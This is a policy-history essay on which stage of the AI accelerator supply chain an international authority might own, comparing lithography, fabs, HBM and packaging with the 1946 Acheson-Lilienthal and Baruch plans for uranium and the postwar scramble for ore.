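# Which Stage of the AI Chip Supply Chain an International Authority Should Own

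## How an AI chip is made, and what owning one stage would mean

AI accelerators are packaged chips built for training and running AI models. Nvidia, the American firm that leads the market, designs its accelerators but does not manufacture them. The parts come from a handful of companies, mostly in East Asia, which depend on machines from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that this narrow supply chain helps make computing power easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. Chips are also physical objects, so a regulator can find large collections of them, count them and keep them from particular users, whereas data, algorithms and trained models can be copied freely.

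Most of the measures in that literature, such as chip registries and reporting rules, leave production privately owned. In 1946 the United States proposed going further with nuclear technology, by having an international authority own the world's uranium mines and the plants that turned uranium into bomb material. A similar authority for AI could hardly take over the whole chip industry, which also supplies phones, cars and laptops. The question is which stages it should own if it could own only one or two.

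The choice depends on how much control a stage gives its owner and how difficult the stage is to transfer. Control means how much AI chip output the owner could stop, how soon, and for how long before others could do without that stage. Difficulty of transfer means how much the authority would have to obtain before it could run the stage: title, staff, know-how, supplier relations and the host state's consent. The obvious candidates are chokepoints, stages that production must pass through and that few firms or sites can perform. The four that stand out are the manufacture of the most advanced lithography machines, leading-edge chip fabrication, high-bandwidth memory production, and advanced packaging.

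### From blank wafer to finished accelerator

Production starts with a wafer, a round slice of silicon usually 300 mm across. In a factory called a fab, workers and robots coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, and a lithography machine shines light through a patterned plate to print one layer of the circuit. Other machines etch the pattern into the surface, add new material and polish the result. This cycle repeats dozens of times to build up the layers.

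The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch firm ASML sells machines that use it. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. Fabs can use them to print finer patterns than a single exposure allows by printing one layer in several passes, a technique called multi-patterning. Grunewald and Akula (2026) report in *High-Bandwidth Memory* that multi-patterning causes more defects and slows production.

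A leading-edge fab uses the densest manufacturing process available. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI hardware, says the Taiwanese firm TSMC has about 90% of the world's advanced capacity. The fab produces wafers, each covered with copies of the same rectangular circuit. Each copy, once cut out, is called a die, and the dies that do an accelerator's arithmetic are called logic dies. The yield is the share of dies that work. Defects fall more or less evenly across a wafer, so a large die is more likely to contain one. AI chip designers still want large dies, and they make them close to the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once, about 850 mm². To fit more silicon into one accelerator, they have to put several dies side by side.

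Other fabs make the memory. The logic dies in an accelerator would often sit idle if they relied on ordinary memory, because they can process data faster than it can supply it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) eases the problem by stacking memory dies, linking them with tiny vertical connections and placing the stack right beside the logic, where there is room for thousands of parallel wires. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States account for 97% of HBM wafer production, according to Grunewald and Akula.

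Advanced packaging joins the logic dies to the HBM stacks. They are set side by side on an interposer, usually a thin piece of silicon that holds only dense wiring, and the assembly is mounted on a base that connects it to the rest of the system. TSMC's version is called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space. The dies are first tested before packaging, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the same data estimates that this testing and cutting up the wafer together take one to four weeks. Packaging, assembly and final tests take about eight more. A failure at the end is expensive because nobody can recover the dies and memory stacks from a bad package.

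Memory is now the most expensive part of an AI chip. According to Epoch AI, it made up 63% of designers' spending on components by the end of 2025, compared with 15% for packaging and 13–14% for logic dies. But these shares are a poor guide to how much control each part would give its owner, because an accelerator without an interposer is as useless as one without memory.

### One year of Nvidia chips, counted in parts

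Nvidia's expected output gives a sense of the scale at which an owner of each stage would operate. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million AI chips in 2026. Together they would supply as much computing power as 23 million H100s, or 23 million "H100-equivalents". The H100 is a 2022 Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit for comparing computing power.

Assume the following about each chip and each wafer:

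- Every chip contains two logic dies of about 850 mm² and eight HBM stacks.
- A 300 mm wafer holds about 60 dies of that size.
- The yield is 70%, so a wafer gives 42 working dies.
- No package fails.

| Item | Calculation | Quantity per year |
|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | 5.9 million × 2 ÷ 42 | about 280,000 |
| HBM stacks | 5.9 million × 8 | about 47 million |
| Finished packages | one per chip | 5.9 million |

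One good logic wafer therefore supplies the logic for 21 accelerators, or roughly 80 H100-equivalents. Producing the whole year's logic takes about 23,000 wafers a month.

The assumed die count follows mostly from geometry. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², enough for 83 dies of 850 mm² if none of it were wasted. Rectangular dies can't fill the space along the wafer's round edge, and a standard approximation, π × 300 ÷ √(2 × 850), gives a loss of about 23 dies, which leaves 60. For a 762 mm² die, the same method gives 69, close to the 72 in Tom's Hardware's *Spitballing Nvidia's RTX 5090 GPU die manufacturing costs*.

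The example's two logic dies and eight memory stacks per chip match Blackwell, Nvidia's main product line this year. TrendForce's *Rubin Faces Delay Risks Amid Ongoing Supply Chain Adjustments* (2026) forecast that Blackwell would make up 71% of the company's high-end shipments in 2026. Its successor, Rubin, has the same layout. Nvidia describes two compute dies at the maximum printable size, and Tom's Hardware reported that a board the company showed in public had eight memory stacks around each pair. Rubin also has one or two small extra dies for input and output, which the example ignores. Each Rubin stack contains twelve memory dies, so if every chip used such stacks, 47 million stacks would contain well over half a billion memory dies. The older Hopper chips still in the mix have one logic die and fewer stacks, so the example overcounts both for those chips.

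The estimate of 280,000 wafers is closer to a minimum than a midpoint, because it assumes a generous yield. In its cost model of the B200, a Blackwell chip, Epoch AI uses die yields from 40% to 70% and treats 60% as most likely. At 60%, the year's output needs about 330,000 wafers. Packaging losses raise the number further, since every failed package wastes two good dies and eight stacks. If one package in ten also failed, Nvidia would need about 364,000 wafers and 52 million stacks.

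The example also leaves out the chips that Google, Amazon and AMD design. Judging by how much of each component these companies and Nvidia used in 2025, including them would raise the totals by roughly 30% to 50%. The components in each chip can also change quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray* describes a version with four compute dies and a terabyte of memory, due in 2027. Epoch AI has since noted reports that the denser racks for it have been delayed to 2028, and that Nvidia is considering versions with as little as 192 GB because memory is scarce.

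### Five questions for every stage

The same five questions apply to each candidate:

1. What share of AI chips needs the stage?
2. How much non-AI production passes through it?
3. How long after a halt would chip output fall?
4. How long would a determined state need to replace the stage, and at what cost?
5. What must change hands for the authority to run it?

The first question matters because some accelerators are made without a stage that most need. Huawei relies on a Chinese fab that uses DUV machines, and it sells one model without HBM. Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power. An authority that owned ASML or all three big memory makers could not directly stop production of those Huawei chips. Whether that is a serious gap depends on how many such chips there are, how good they are, and how fast their makers could expand once everyone else had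 stopped.

The stages differ widely in how much of their output goes to uses other than AI. In 2025 the four largest American designers took about 90% of the world's HBM by value and 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, but only about 10% of advanced logic wafers, according to Epoch AI (its other analyses put the wafer share at 11% and 12%). An authority that bought the packaging lines would therefore own a business devoted almost entirely to AI. If it bought the fabs instead, it would become responsible for the processors in the world's phones and PCs, and every company that sells those devices would care how it ran the fabs.

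A partial halt is also less effective at a stage that AI chips share with other industries. If the authority shut a tenth of the world's leading-edge fabs, AI designers could outbid phone makers for wafers from the rest, and AI chip output might not fall at all. According to Epoch AI, designers short of logic capacity in 2024 and 2025 could bid for a larger share of it, while those short of memory or packaging had to wait for new capacity. Shutting a tenth of packaging would therefore cut AI chip output far more directly. This difference may shrink over the next few years, since Epoch expects AI chips to take a growing share of advanced wafers.

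A halt at one stage reduces the supply of finished chips only after a delay, because chips that have already passed that stage keep arriving. Packaging starts roughly eight weeks before an accelerator ships. Finished logic wafers leave the fab about ten weeks before shipping, by Epoch AI's estimate, and work on them begins well before that. The delay is longer still if the halt stops new memory wafers, since Epoch AI allows five months from a new memory wafer to a finished chip. Stocks of finished chips add to the delay. Nvidia reportedly held about 700,000 finished H200 chips at the end of 2025, equal to six weeks of production at the 2026 rate, although the H200 is an older and weaker model.

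If ASML stopped delivering lithography machines tomorrow, fabs would keep printing wafers with the machines they already had. The halt would first slow the growth of chip output, and would lower output only as those machines wore out or ran short of parts and service.

The fourth question determines when the authority's control over supply ends. That control begins when output falls and lasts until someone else's substitute comes on line, so a stage that can cut output within two months is worth little if a rival can rebuild it within a year. A "determined state" here is one that will spend heavily and accept poor returns to have its own supply. Private companies would also fund substitutes. During the current memory shortage, large customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and even for its EUV machines. But money alone does not close the gap quickly. China's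 leading memory maker, CXMT, has bought large quantities of foreign equipment, yet Grunewald and Akula found it making HBM comparable to what South Korean firms first produced in 2016, with plans that would leave it three to four years behind.

Taking over a fab is partly a legal matter, and the shares can be transferred within a day if the owners and the host government agree. Running the plant also requires outside suppliers, which provide its tools and then the parts and maintenance that keep them working. Grunewald and Akula recommend that the Netherlands bar ASML from servicing the machines it has already sold to China, because those machines would deteriorate without the service. An authority's fab would slowly deteriorate in the same way if the authority fell out with its suppliers or their governments.

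### Why hard to copy tends to mean hard to hand over

The authority wants a stage that rivals cannot easily rebuild but that it can take over and run. These aims, covered by the fourth and fifth questions, tend to conflict because in chipmaking, rebuilding a stage and taking one over often both require experience that only a particular workforce has.

Yield shows how much that experience can matter. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without a defect is e^(−A × D), where A is the die's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. In Epoch AI's illustration, a process that yields 70% on a 137 mm² phone chip would yield only about 12% on an 800 mm² die. On the worked example's 850 mm² die, it would yield 11%. A fab with that defect rate would get six or seven good dies from each wafer, instead of the 42 it would get at a 70% yield, and would need about 1.8 million wafers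 instead of 280,000 to make the logic for Nvidia's 5.9 million chips. To reach 70% on dies that large, the fab would have to cut its defects per square centimetre to about one sixth.

Part of such a difference comes from better tools, and much of the rest comes from engineers who have run a line for years and know what goes wrong on it. They learn this by manufacturing in volume. Huawei, for example, plans to use several generations of phone chips, which ship in the tens of millions, to test a new method of stacking logic dies before using it in an AI chip in 2030.

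A state trying to copy a leading fab has to build this experience from scratch, which is why the fab's owner would keep control for so long. But an authority that acquired the fab and lost its engineers would be in nearly the same position, making only a fraction of the chips that its world-leading equipment could produce.

Unlike a rival trying to copy the company, the authority could buy it as a going concern and ask everyone to stay. Many engineers might not care who held the shares. Keeping the staff would make the transfer much easier, provided the host state and the suppliers cooperated. But the authority would then depend on a workforce drawn mostly from one country, and other member states might well object. It could respond by documenting its methods and training staff from many nations. That would make it less dependent on the original team, but it would also teach many people how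 to build a competing plant.

How much an authority gains by owning a stage depends on why that stage is hard to copy. Ownership can give the authority most of what it needs if the obstacle is a physical asset, but rather little if the obstacle is skill or the goodwill of suppliers. Uranium ore is close to a pure case of a physical asset, because no state can manufacture a deposit and whoever holds the land and the mining rights can hire miners.

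## Why the 1946 plan chose uranium mines and production plants

The idea of an international owner for uranium came from a five-member board of consultants to the US State Department. David Lilienthal, head of a federal power agency, chaired it, and Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, was its physics expert. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, endorsed the board's work. The State Department released the resulting *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, as a basis for public discussion but had not yet adopted it as policy.

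According to OSTI's *international control*, a history from the US Energy Department, the board followed Oppenheimer's lead in relying less on inspectors than on an authority that would own whatever a country needs to make atomic weapons. The board could not rely on secrecy for long, because it expected other countries to catch up and America's position to change profoundly within five to twenty years. The plan focused on uranium because a state that knew everything about bombs still could not build one without the raw material, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted by Los Alamos National Laboratory.

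### Why uranium set a boundary to the problem

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* first had to determine whether any material was worth controlling. It said the task would be vastly harder if something as common as clay or iron could yield atomic energy.

The physics was reassuring because every bomb and every reactor had to begin with uranium. Atomic nuclei release energy on a large scale only if they are very light or very heavy. Light nuclei release it when they fuse, as in the sun, but fusion needs temperatures of many millions of degrees, and the board saw no way to sustain it on earth. Heavy nuclei release energy when they split. To be useful, the splitting has to spread in a chain reaction, in which neutrons from one split nucleus go on to split others. Uranium is the only natural substance that can keep such a reaction going. Hydrogen bombs, which came six years later, did not remove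 the need for uranium, because they need a fission bomb to set them off.

Thorium, which is slightly more abundant than uranium, cannot sustain a chain reaction without it. But a state with a fair amount of uranium could use it to turn thorium into an explosive. The board reasoned that perfect control of uranium would be enough, but because no control is perfect, it wanted the authority to hold thorium too, in case some uranium leaked out.

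Even an indispensable material can be too widespread for an authority to own. Small concentrations of uranium occur all over the world, and the board expected prospectors to find many new sources. It relied on the opinion that high concentrations form only under very special geological conditions, which would limit the area the authority had to survey and control. This was the weakest part of the case, because the board itself described the opinion as "apparently the view of the authorities" and few governments had yet had a reason to search hard for uranium. The metal's limited commercial use in 1946 helped the case, since a takeover would disrupt few businesses.

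### What the authority would own and what it would license

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* divided atomic activities into "dangerous" ones, which its Atomic Development Authority would own and run, and "safe" ones, which would be left open to countries and companies, mostly under licence. The board did not give the authority a total monopoly because it thought one would be hard to live under and might lose the plan the support it needed.

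An activity counted as dangerous, whatever the operator intended, if it solved any of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, or building a weapon from the product. Uranium-235 makes up less than 1% of natural uranium, and separation plants enrich it to the purity a bomb needs. Plutonium forms when uranium absorbs neutrons in a reactor. The test also covered equipment that could solve one of these problems after "subtle alterations".

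| Activity | Who would run it |
|---|---|
| Prospecting, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | The authority |
| Enriching uranium-235 | The authority |
| Running reactors that make plutonium, and plants that extract it | The authority |
| Research on atomic explosives | The authority |
| Large power reactors using "denatured" fuel | Countries or companies, under licence, with design review and frequent visits |
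| Small reactors for research or for making radioactive materials | Countries or companies, under licence, with light inspection |
| Using radioactive tracers in science and medicine | Anyone |

The authority would own uranium and thorium deposits, or control them under effective leases, wherever they occurred in useful quantities. It would do all the mining, run the refineries, hold the stockpiles, and sell the vanadium and radium that came out with the ore. It would also own plants like the American ones at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which separated uranium-235, and Hanford, Washington, which made plutonium.

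The authority would also own the fuel in reactors run by others. A country that wanted a research reactor would submit the design, obtain a licence and lease the fuel from the authority. The lease would give the authority's staff a right of entry, and the board hoped they would come as visiting researchers or engineers with useful advice, and inspect while they were there.

Much of the "safe" list depended on denaturing, which meant adding a material to uranium-235 or plutonium so that it could still be used as fuel but not in known bomb designs. Reversing this would take a complex plant, though one smaller than Oak Ridge or Hanford. The board estimated that a country that diverted the fuel from a large power reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons.

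Confidence in denaturing soon weakened. In April 1946 the State Department issued a statement, now attached to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, to correct public misunderstanding of how much safety denaturing could offer. The less protection it offered, the more of the reactors on the report's "safe" list belonged on the list of dangerous activities.

### Why any other mine would be a "red light"

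The board's main argument for ownership was that it would make violations easier to detect. If countries could mine uranium but promised to use it only for peaceful purposes, an inspector visiting a mine would see the same miners, ore and trucks whether or not the government was planning a bomb. To prove a violation, the inspector would have to follow the ore through every later step or establish what the government intended to do with it.

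If the authority alone may mine uranium, any mine that someone else opens is a violation from the first day, whatever its purpose. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* called such a mine a "red light". Other governments could treat it as a warning without waiting for evidence that anyone had misused the ore.

The board applied the same reasoning to plutonium. If a treaty let countries run plutonium-producing reactors for power but banned them from using the plutonium in bombs, no inspections could give reasonable security against diversion. Rivalry would make things worse, because each country would have a motive to cheat and only good faith and policing to restrain it. If the authority ran all such reactors, building another one or interfering with the authority's plants would be a clear warning sign.

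The board acknowledged that someone would still have to find hidden mines. It wanted the authority to survey the world's geology continuously and to have the right to return to any region as knowledge improved. It hoped the authority would need access to fewer places as surveyors ruled areas out. If the authority suspected a site it had no normal right to enter, it might present its evidence to the International Court, which could then ask the country concerned to admit the authority's staff. The board planned no large-scale inspection beyond raw materials. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* dismissed the idea of outlawing atomic energy and enforcing the ban with "an army of inspectors roaming the earth."

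Ownership would also make the inspectors more knowledgeable. The board doubted that an agency that only policed others could attract or keep good scientists, and thought it would soon know too little to recognise a new danger. An agency that ran mines and reactors itself would know what they looked like and how they could go wrong. It could also make its operations easier to audit, by leaving alone deposits that were hard to account for or choosing a separation method that was easier to control.

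This argument supports an exclusive right to operate more directly than it supports ownership, because an unlicensed mine would be just as clear a warning sign under a licensing system. Ownership adds protection at the lawful mines, because no national operator is there to divert the ore. The value of that protection depends on how easily an outside inspector could detect diversion from a lawful site, which turned out to differ between mines and plants.

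### Why the board wanted both stages

The plan included plants as well as mines because the board treated each stage as dangerous by itself, even though a bomb-maker would need the others too. Even if perfect control of uranium would have been enough, a country might obtain some ore despite the controls. It would still have to enrich the ore or run it through a reactor, and a ban on national plants would give the authority a second chance to stop it. Control of mines also would not cover ore that had already been mined. The United States had stockpiles of raw material and bombs, and its plants were running.

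The authority would also need the plants to supply fuel for peaceful power. Licensed power reactors would run on denatured fuel, which only the dangerous plants could make. Making this fuel also releases energy, and the board estimated that each kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one kilowatt from a dangerous one. The authority would therefore have to own about half of any large atomic power industry.

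The plants would not have been enough without the mines either. A bomb could be made from uranium-235 or plutonium. Both came from mined uranium, but they were produced in different plants, so an authority that held only the separation plants would not have controlled plutonium.

The board also expected evasion to fail because it would take so many separate steps, several of them hard to conceal. For example, if a state had an even chance of hiding each of a mine, a refinery and a separation plant, and those chances were independent, it would have one chance in eight of hiding all three. In practice the odds would be higher because the chances are not independent. A government that can close off a region to hide a mine can hide a plant there too.

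Some steps are also much easier to detect than others. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946) found that mines, separation plants, reactors and plutonium extraction plants all have distinctive features that help reveal them. Refineries are harder to detect, and secret bomb assembly is almost impossible to detect. An authority that waited until this last stage would be too late, which is a strong reason to own an earlier one.

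### Raw materials first

The board's transition plan put control of raw materials first. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* called it "an essential prerequisite for all further progress" and the first job the authority had to undertake. The treaty might even require the authority to certify that it had satisfactory control of raw materials before it took on some of its other functions.

One practical reason was that the surveys would force the authority to settle early how its staff could enter other countries, which was both a technical and a political problem. The board also expected quick progress on raw materials to reduce the need for more burdensome kinds of inspection later. Control could also start without moving any ore, which mattered because the treaty might limit the authority's freedom to move ore between countries in its early years.

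The rest of the timetable was open to negotiation, including the transfer or closure of Oak Ridge, Hanford and the Los Alamos laboratory, and the fate of the existing bombs and bomb material. The board held that the order of these steps would affect whether governments accepted the plan but not whether it could work.

That distinction is doubtful. The plants and bombs would remain on American soil until the last steps, and the board told its American readers that a breakdown at any point in the transition would leave the United States "in a favorable position". Soviet readers could see this too. Other countries would have to open their territory to surveyors near the beginning, while the United States would give up its most valuable assets on dates nobody had set. The plan could not work unless governments accepted this sequence, because otherwise the authority would never exist.

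### How control would extend to new materials

The board wanted a system that would work for ten or twenty years and could change after that. It was willing to ignore every material except uranium and thorium. It argued that if others became usable, adding them to a working system would be far easier than setting up the system.

The authority had to know more than anyone else to recognize when a safe activity had become dangerous, so the board assigned it research on atomic explosives. The treaty would also need a procedure for moving an activity from the safe list to the dangerous one. The board asked how the authority could take back activities that countries were already running, but left the procedure to negotiators. By the time the authority tried to take back an activity, a country might have built an industry around it and would have good reason to resist.

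The case for choosing uranium mines has held up better than the case for choosing production plants. Oak Ridge was so large and used so much power that a secret copy was hard to imagine. The board thought this would quite probably always be true, but warned that it was "not a law of nature". Gas centrifuges later did the same work in much smaller buildings with a small fraction of the electricity. Bombs still need uranium, however, because that requirement comes from physics rather than 1940s engineering.

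### From owning mines to owning ore

The plan's position on mine ownership began to change almost at once. Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Truman to present the American proposal, addressed the UN commission on 14 June 1946. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he called control of raw materials "a keystone of the plan" and repeated the detection argument, but he did not ask for ownership of every mine. The authority would bring uranium and thorium under its "dominion", and the exact form of control would depend on the geology and economics of each type of deposit. He wanted the authority to have complete managerial control of production plants and to own their output.

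The UN commission's report of 31 December 1946 stated that ownership of mines, and of ore still in the ground, was "not to be regarded as mandatory". Controls had to begin when the ore left the ground, and they could be accounting, inspection, supervision, management or licensing, depending on the stage.

The commission decided this by asking at each stage whether an outsider could keep track of the material. At a mine, inspectors could prevent diversion if they had guards, unrestricted access and their own means of weighing and testing the ore. At a refinery, they would need a little more, including the right to shut the plant for cleaning and a full count.

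A separation plant held large amounts of uranium at many different concentrations, and nobody could measure it precisely enough to match what went in with what came out. At plutonium extraction plants, operators could not say exactly how much plutonium the reactor had made, and a thief could pass off stolen material as normal losses. The commission wanted the managers of both kinds of plant to answer to the international agency. It wanted this even if measurement improved, because a state could put pure material into a bomb within days.

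The same accounting error is more dangerous at the plant than at the mines. Suppose a plant produces 1,000 kg of uranium-235 a year and its accounts can be wrong by 3%. Then 30 kg could disappear unnoticed, and inspectors today treat 25 kg, in highly enriched form, as roughly enough for one bomb. Natural uranium is about 0.71% uranium-235, so the plant needs at least 141 tonnes of it. With the same 3% error, 4.2 tonnes could disappear from the mines, containing the same 30 kg of uranium-235. But whoever took it would still need a separation plant or a reactor to make a bomb from it.

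The UN Atomic Energy Commission did not discuss who should own the material itself until its second and third reports, of September 1947 and May 1948. Its *Index to the Three Reports of the Commission* (1949) has entries for ownership and purchase of uranium and thorium, for licences and quotas at mines, and for payments to mine owners for their losses. These entries fit an arrangement in which owners kept their mines and the agency bought what they mined.

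| Proposal | Mines and ore in the ground | Ore once extracted | Plants that make bomb material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acheson-Lilienthal, March 1946 | Authority owns or leases the deposits and does all the mining | Authority owns it | Authority owns and runs them |
| Baruch, June 1946 | Authority's "dominion", in a form that varies by deposit | Authority's "dominion" | Authority has managerial control and owns the product |
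| UN commission, December 1946 | Ownership not mandatory; inspection is enough | Controls apply; ownership undecided | Agency manages separation and extraction plants, and some reactors |
| UN commission, 1947–48 | Licences, quotas and compensation for mine owners | Entries for ownership and purchase | Entries for ownership, operation and management |

Within a year, the case for owning mines had weakened, but the case for running the plants remained strong. The commission still wanted tight control over mines but had concluded that inspection could provide it. Owning the ore once it is extracted gives most of the benefits of owning the mine, as long as nobody can take ore away without the inspectors noticing.

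None of these versions came into force. The Soviet Union preferred a ban on atomic weapons combined with national ownership. Its proposals provided for inspecting mines and plants and accounting for materials, according to Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *United Nations Atomic Energy News* (1947). The UN Atomic Energy Commission announced an impasse in its *Third Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1948). State Department records show that the Security Council voted nine to two for the majority's plan on 22 June 1948, but a Soviet veto blocked it. The failure reveals little about whether the board had picked the right stage, because the two sides also disagreed about vetoes, punishments and when the United States would give up its bombs. The documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* also suggest that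 Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement possible or desirable. But the majority had stopped insisting on owning mines in 1946, and this concession did not win Soviet consent.

### Mines and plants under the five questions

The five questions for chip stages can be put to the two uranium stages as they stood in 1946.

| Question | Mines and refineries | Separation plants and plutonium reactors |
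|---|---|---|
| Share of bombs that need the stage | All | All need one route or the other |
| Other production | Small commercial uses of uranium; vanadium and radium as by-products | Radioactive materials, and later electricity |
| Delay before a halt cuts output | As long as the ore stocks last | Short for new bomb material; existing bombs remain |
| Time to replace the stage | Depends on finding ore or using poor ore | Several years from scratch; about one year if a state seizes a working plant |
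| What must change hands | Deposits or leases, refineries, stocks and access for surveyors | Plants, operators and know-how |

Baruch told the commission that another country might need several years to produce a bomb from nothing. Once the authority had built plants around the world, he warned, a government that seized one might need only twelve months, or less if it had prepared in secret. The board estimated that it would take a year or more after a seizure to produce enough weapons to influence a war.

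*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among countries because, as long as they all stood in the United States, other governments had no protection except American good intentions. This meant accepting the risk that a government would seize the plant on its territory. The report acknowledged that the authority could not defend a plant against the country around it, and that any UN guard would be little more than a token. But if one government seized its plant, the others would still have theirs and about a year's warning.

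Nobody could give a comparable figure for mines. A state that lost access to rich ore could search for a new deposit or pay more to extract uranium from poor ore. The board wanted the authority itself to study extraction from poor ore. But it did not estimate how long either option would take a determined government, although the whole case for owning mines depended on that figure.

Mines were easier to staff than production plants, because almost everyone who knew how to run Oak Ridge and Hanford was in the United States. The board expected the authority to recruit internationally and the American government to share practical knowledge as each stage required it. But surveyors had to be able to enter any country that might have uranium, while the plants to be transferred were all in the United States. The authority would also have to compensate the owners of deposits, on terms the board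 left to negotiators. A government that wanted only the ore could buy it without waiting for those terms, as the United States and Britain had been doing since 1944.

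## The attempt to buy up the world's uranium ore, 1944 to 1949

The United States and Britain tried to gain control of the world's uranium before either had a bomb. In June 1944 they set up the Combined Development Trust to buy uranium and thorium ore. Its chairman was General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Combined Development Trust* (2014), Groves wanted to supply the project and to keep other countries, especially the Soviet Union, from building bombs. Physics Today's *The secret search for uranium in Cold War Morocco* recounts that American geologists thought exploitable deposits were rare enough to justify trying to control them all.

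Groves first had to find out where the ore was. He started a secret survey, code-named the Murray Hill Area Project. Its staff read tens of thousands of documents, most in foreign languages, and compiled information on more than fifty countries. To avoid questions from Congress, the Manhattan Project moved tens of millions of dollars into Groves's personal bank account, which he used to pay for the survey and the Trust's purchases.

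### Buying the ore but not the mines

The most important source was the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo. Belgium's foreign minister, Paul-Henri Spaak, set out the terms in *The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs (Spaak) to the American Ambassador* (1944). The Trust would buy ore containing about 3.44 million pounds of uranium oxide, or 1,560 tonnes. The American and British governments would also have first refusal on all Congolese uranium and thorium until ten years after the contract was complete.

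The mine stayed with its Belgian owner. Belgium could keep some ore for research and industry, and it won a promise of a share in any commercial use of the ore for energy. The Trust had therefore bought a long-term claim on the mine's output, but it depended on Belgium to honour that claim.

Emptying the mine was one protection against a change of heart. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*, the body that supervised the Trust, record Groves's hope that the Congo deposits would be exhausted within ten years. The Trust was also seeking complete control of Portugal's uranium. British negotiators had secured control over exports of monazite, a sand that contains thorium, from Travancore, a princely state in India. Mining there had stopped while talks continued.

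Sellers soon realised they had bargaining power. The Congo mine's sales company insisted on protection against inflation, and the Trust agreed to a 15% premium on the American share of the price. Groves also warned the committee of a worldwide trend towards nationalising uranium.

### Groves's three percentages

Groves reported the survey's results to the committee's chairman on 3 December 1945, in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*. He divided the world's uranium into three groups by how soon and how cheaply anyone could mine it.

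| Uranium | Share under the Trust countries' control | Holders of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Output of countries already producing | 97% | Not named |
| Large lower-grade deposits that could soon be mined commercially | 60%, in South Africa | Sweden |
| Large low-grade deposits that might be mined in ten years or more if cost did not matter | 35%, in the United States and India | The Soviet Union and Argentina |

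Each percentage refers to a different group of deposits, so the 35% is not a share of all the world's uranium. Groves called the figures rough approximations, but the Trust's position was clearly strongest for ore already on the market and weakest for ore that only a government indifferent to cost would mine.

Groves acknowledged that there was "no possibility" of complete commercial and political control. He also thought the Soviet Union could probably not make use of its inferior deposits "unless costs of production are completely disregarded." He did not expect that to matter soon. When the committee discussed the letter, its members heard that exploiting the low-grade Soviet and Argentine deposits would require a revolution in extraction technique. They then reaffirmed the policy of seeking exclusive control of all deposits worldwide.

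They should have worried more about another figure in the letter, Groves's assumption that an atomic project needed a working stock of at least 100 tons of uranium and thorium. By January 1947 the Manhattan Project had acquired about 9,100 tonnes, according to Wikipedia's *Manhattan Project feed materials program*. If that had been 97% of everything mined, the remaining 3% would have come to about 280 tonnes, nearly three times Groves's minimum.

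Some scientists on the Manhattan Project had already rejected a raw-materials monopoly as a source of security. In *The Franck Report* (1945), sent to the Secretary of War six months before Groves's letter, they pointed out that the old Czechoslovak deposits lay outside Western control. They also thought the West could not count on the Soviet Union having no large reserves, since it covered a fifth of the earth's land. Their forecast was more accurate than Groves's, even though he based his on a survey of fifty countries and they had no such survey.

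### Where the Soviet Union found its ore

The Soviet Union started with very little uranium ore. *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor, 2021) reports that the secret police counted only 430 tons of available ore in the spring of 1945. Most known Soviet deposits were poor and scattered around the Fergana Valley in Central Asia. Before the war, uranium from such deposits had cost ten times as much to extract as any other metal. Miners in the Pamir Mountains sent their ore out on donkeys and sometimes camels, according to *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001).

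The Soviet Union got its first substantial supply of uranium in 1945, when a Soviet team in Germany found about 100 tons of already mined uranium compounds, some of which the Germans had taken from occupied Belgium. This stock supplied the first Soviet reactor, a research machine that held 45 tonnes of uranium and started up on 25 December 1946. The Trust's contracts covered the Congo's future production, not material that had already left Belgium.

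The Red Army occupied Czechoslovakia's Jáchymov mines in August 1945. On 23 November, ten days before Groves wrote his letter, the Soviet and Czechoslovak governments signed a secret treaty that made the Soviet Union the sole buyer of Czechoslovak uranium, at a price covering production costs plus a normal profit. Zeman suggests in *Czech Uranium and Stalin's Bomb* that the treaty may have been modeled on the Trust's own agreement with Belgium, since Soviet spies had reported on the Manhattan Project in detail. German prisoners of war made up nearly half the Jáchymov workforce in 1948, and convicts began to arrive the next year.

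The larger find was across the border in Saxony, in the Soviet zone of Germany. In August 1945 nobody knew that Saxony had the richest uranium deposits in Europe, and Groves's letter did not even list it among the places where new discoveries seemed likely. A Soviet-led search began there that September, and miners brought up the first tons the following April. The history published by Wismut, the company that ran the mines, puts output for 1946 at only 17.2 tonnes. By 1950–51 Wismut had about 200,000 employees.

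Shamberg gives the following quantities, in tonnes of uranium. The second column covers East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Poland.

| Year | Central Asia | Eastern Europe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | No figure | 60 | At least 60 |
| 1947 | 66 | 209 | 275 |
| 1948 | 136 | 447 | 583 |
| 1949 | 200 | 979 | 1,179 |

By 1948 the Soviet Union was mining enough uranium for industrial-scale production, according to the Nuclear Museum. It started its first plutonium-producing reactor that June and tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

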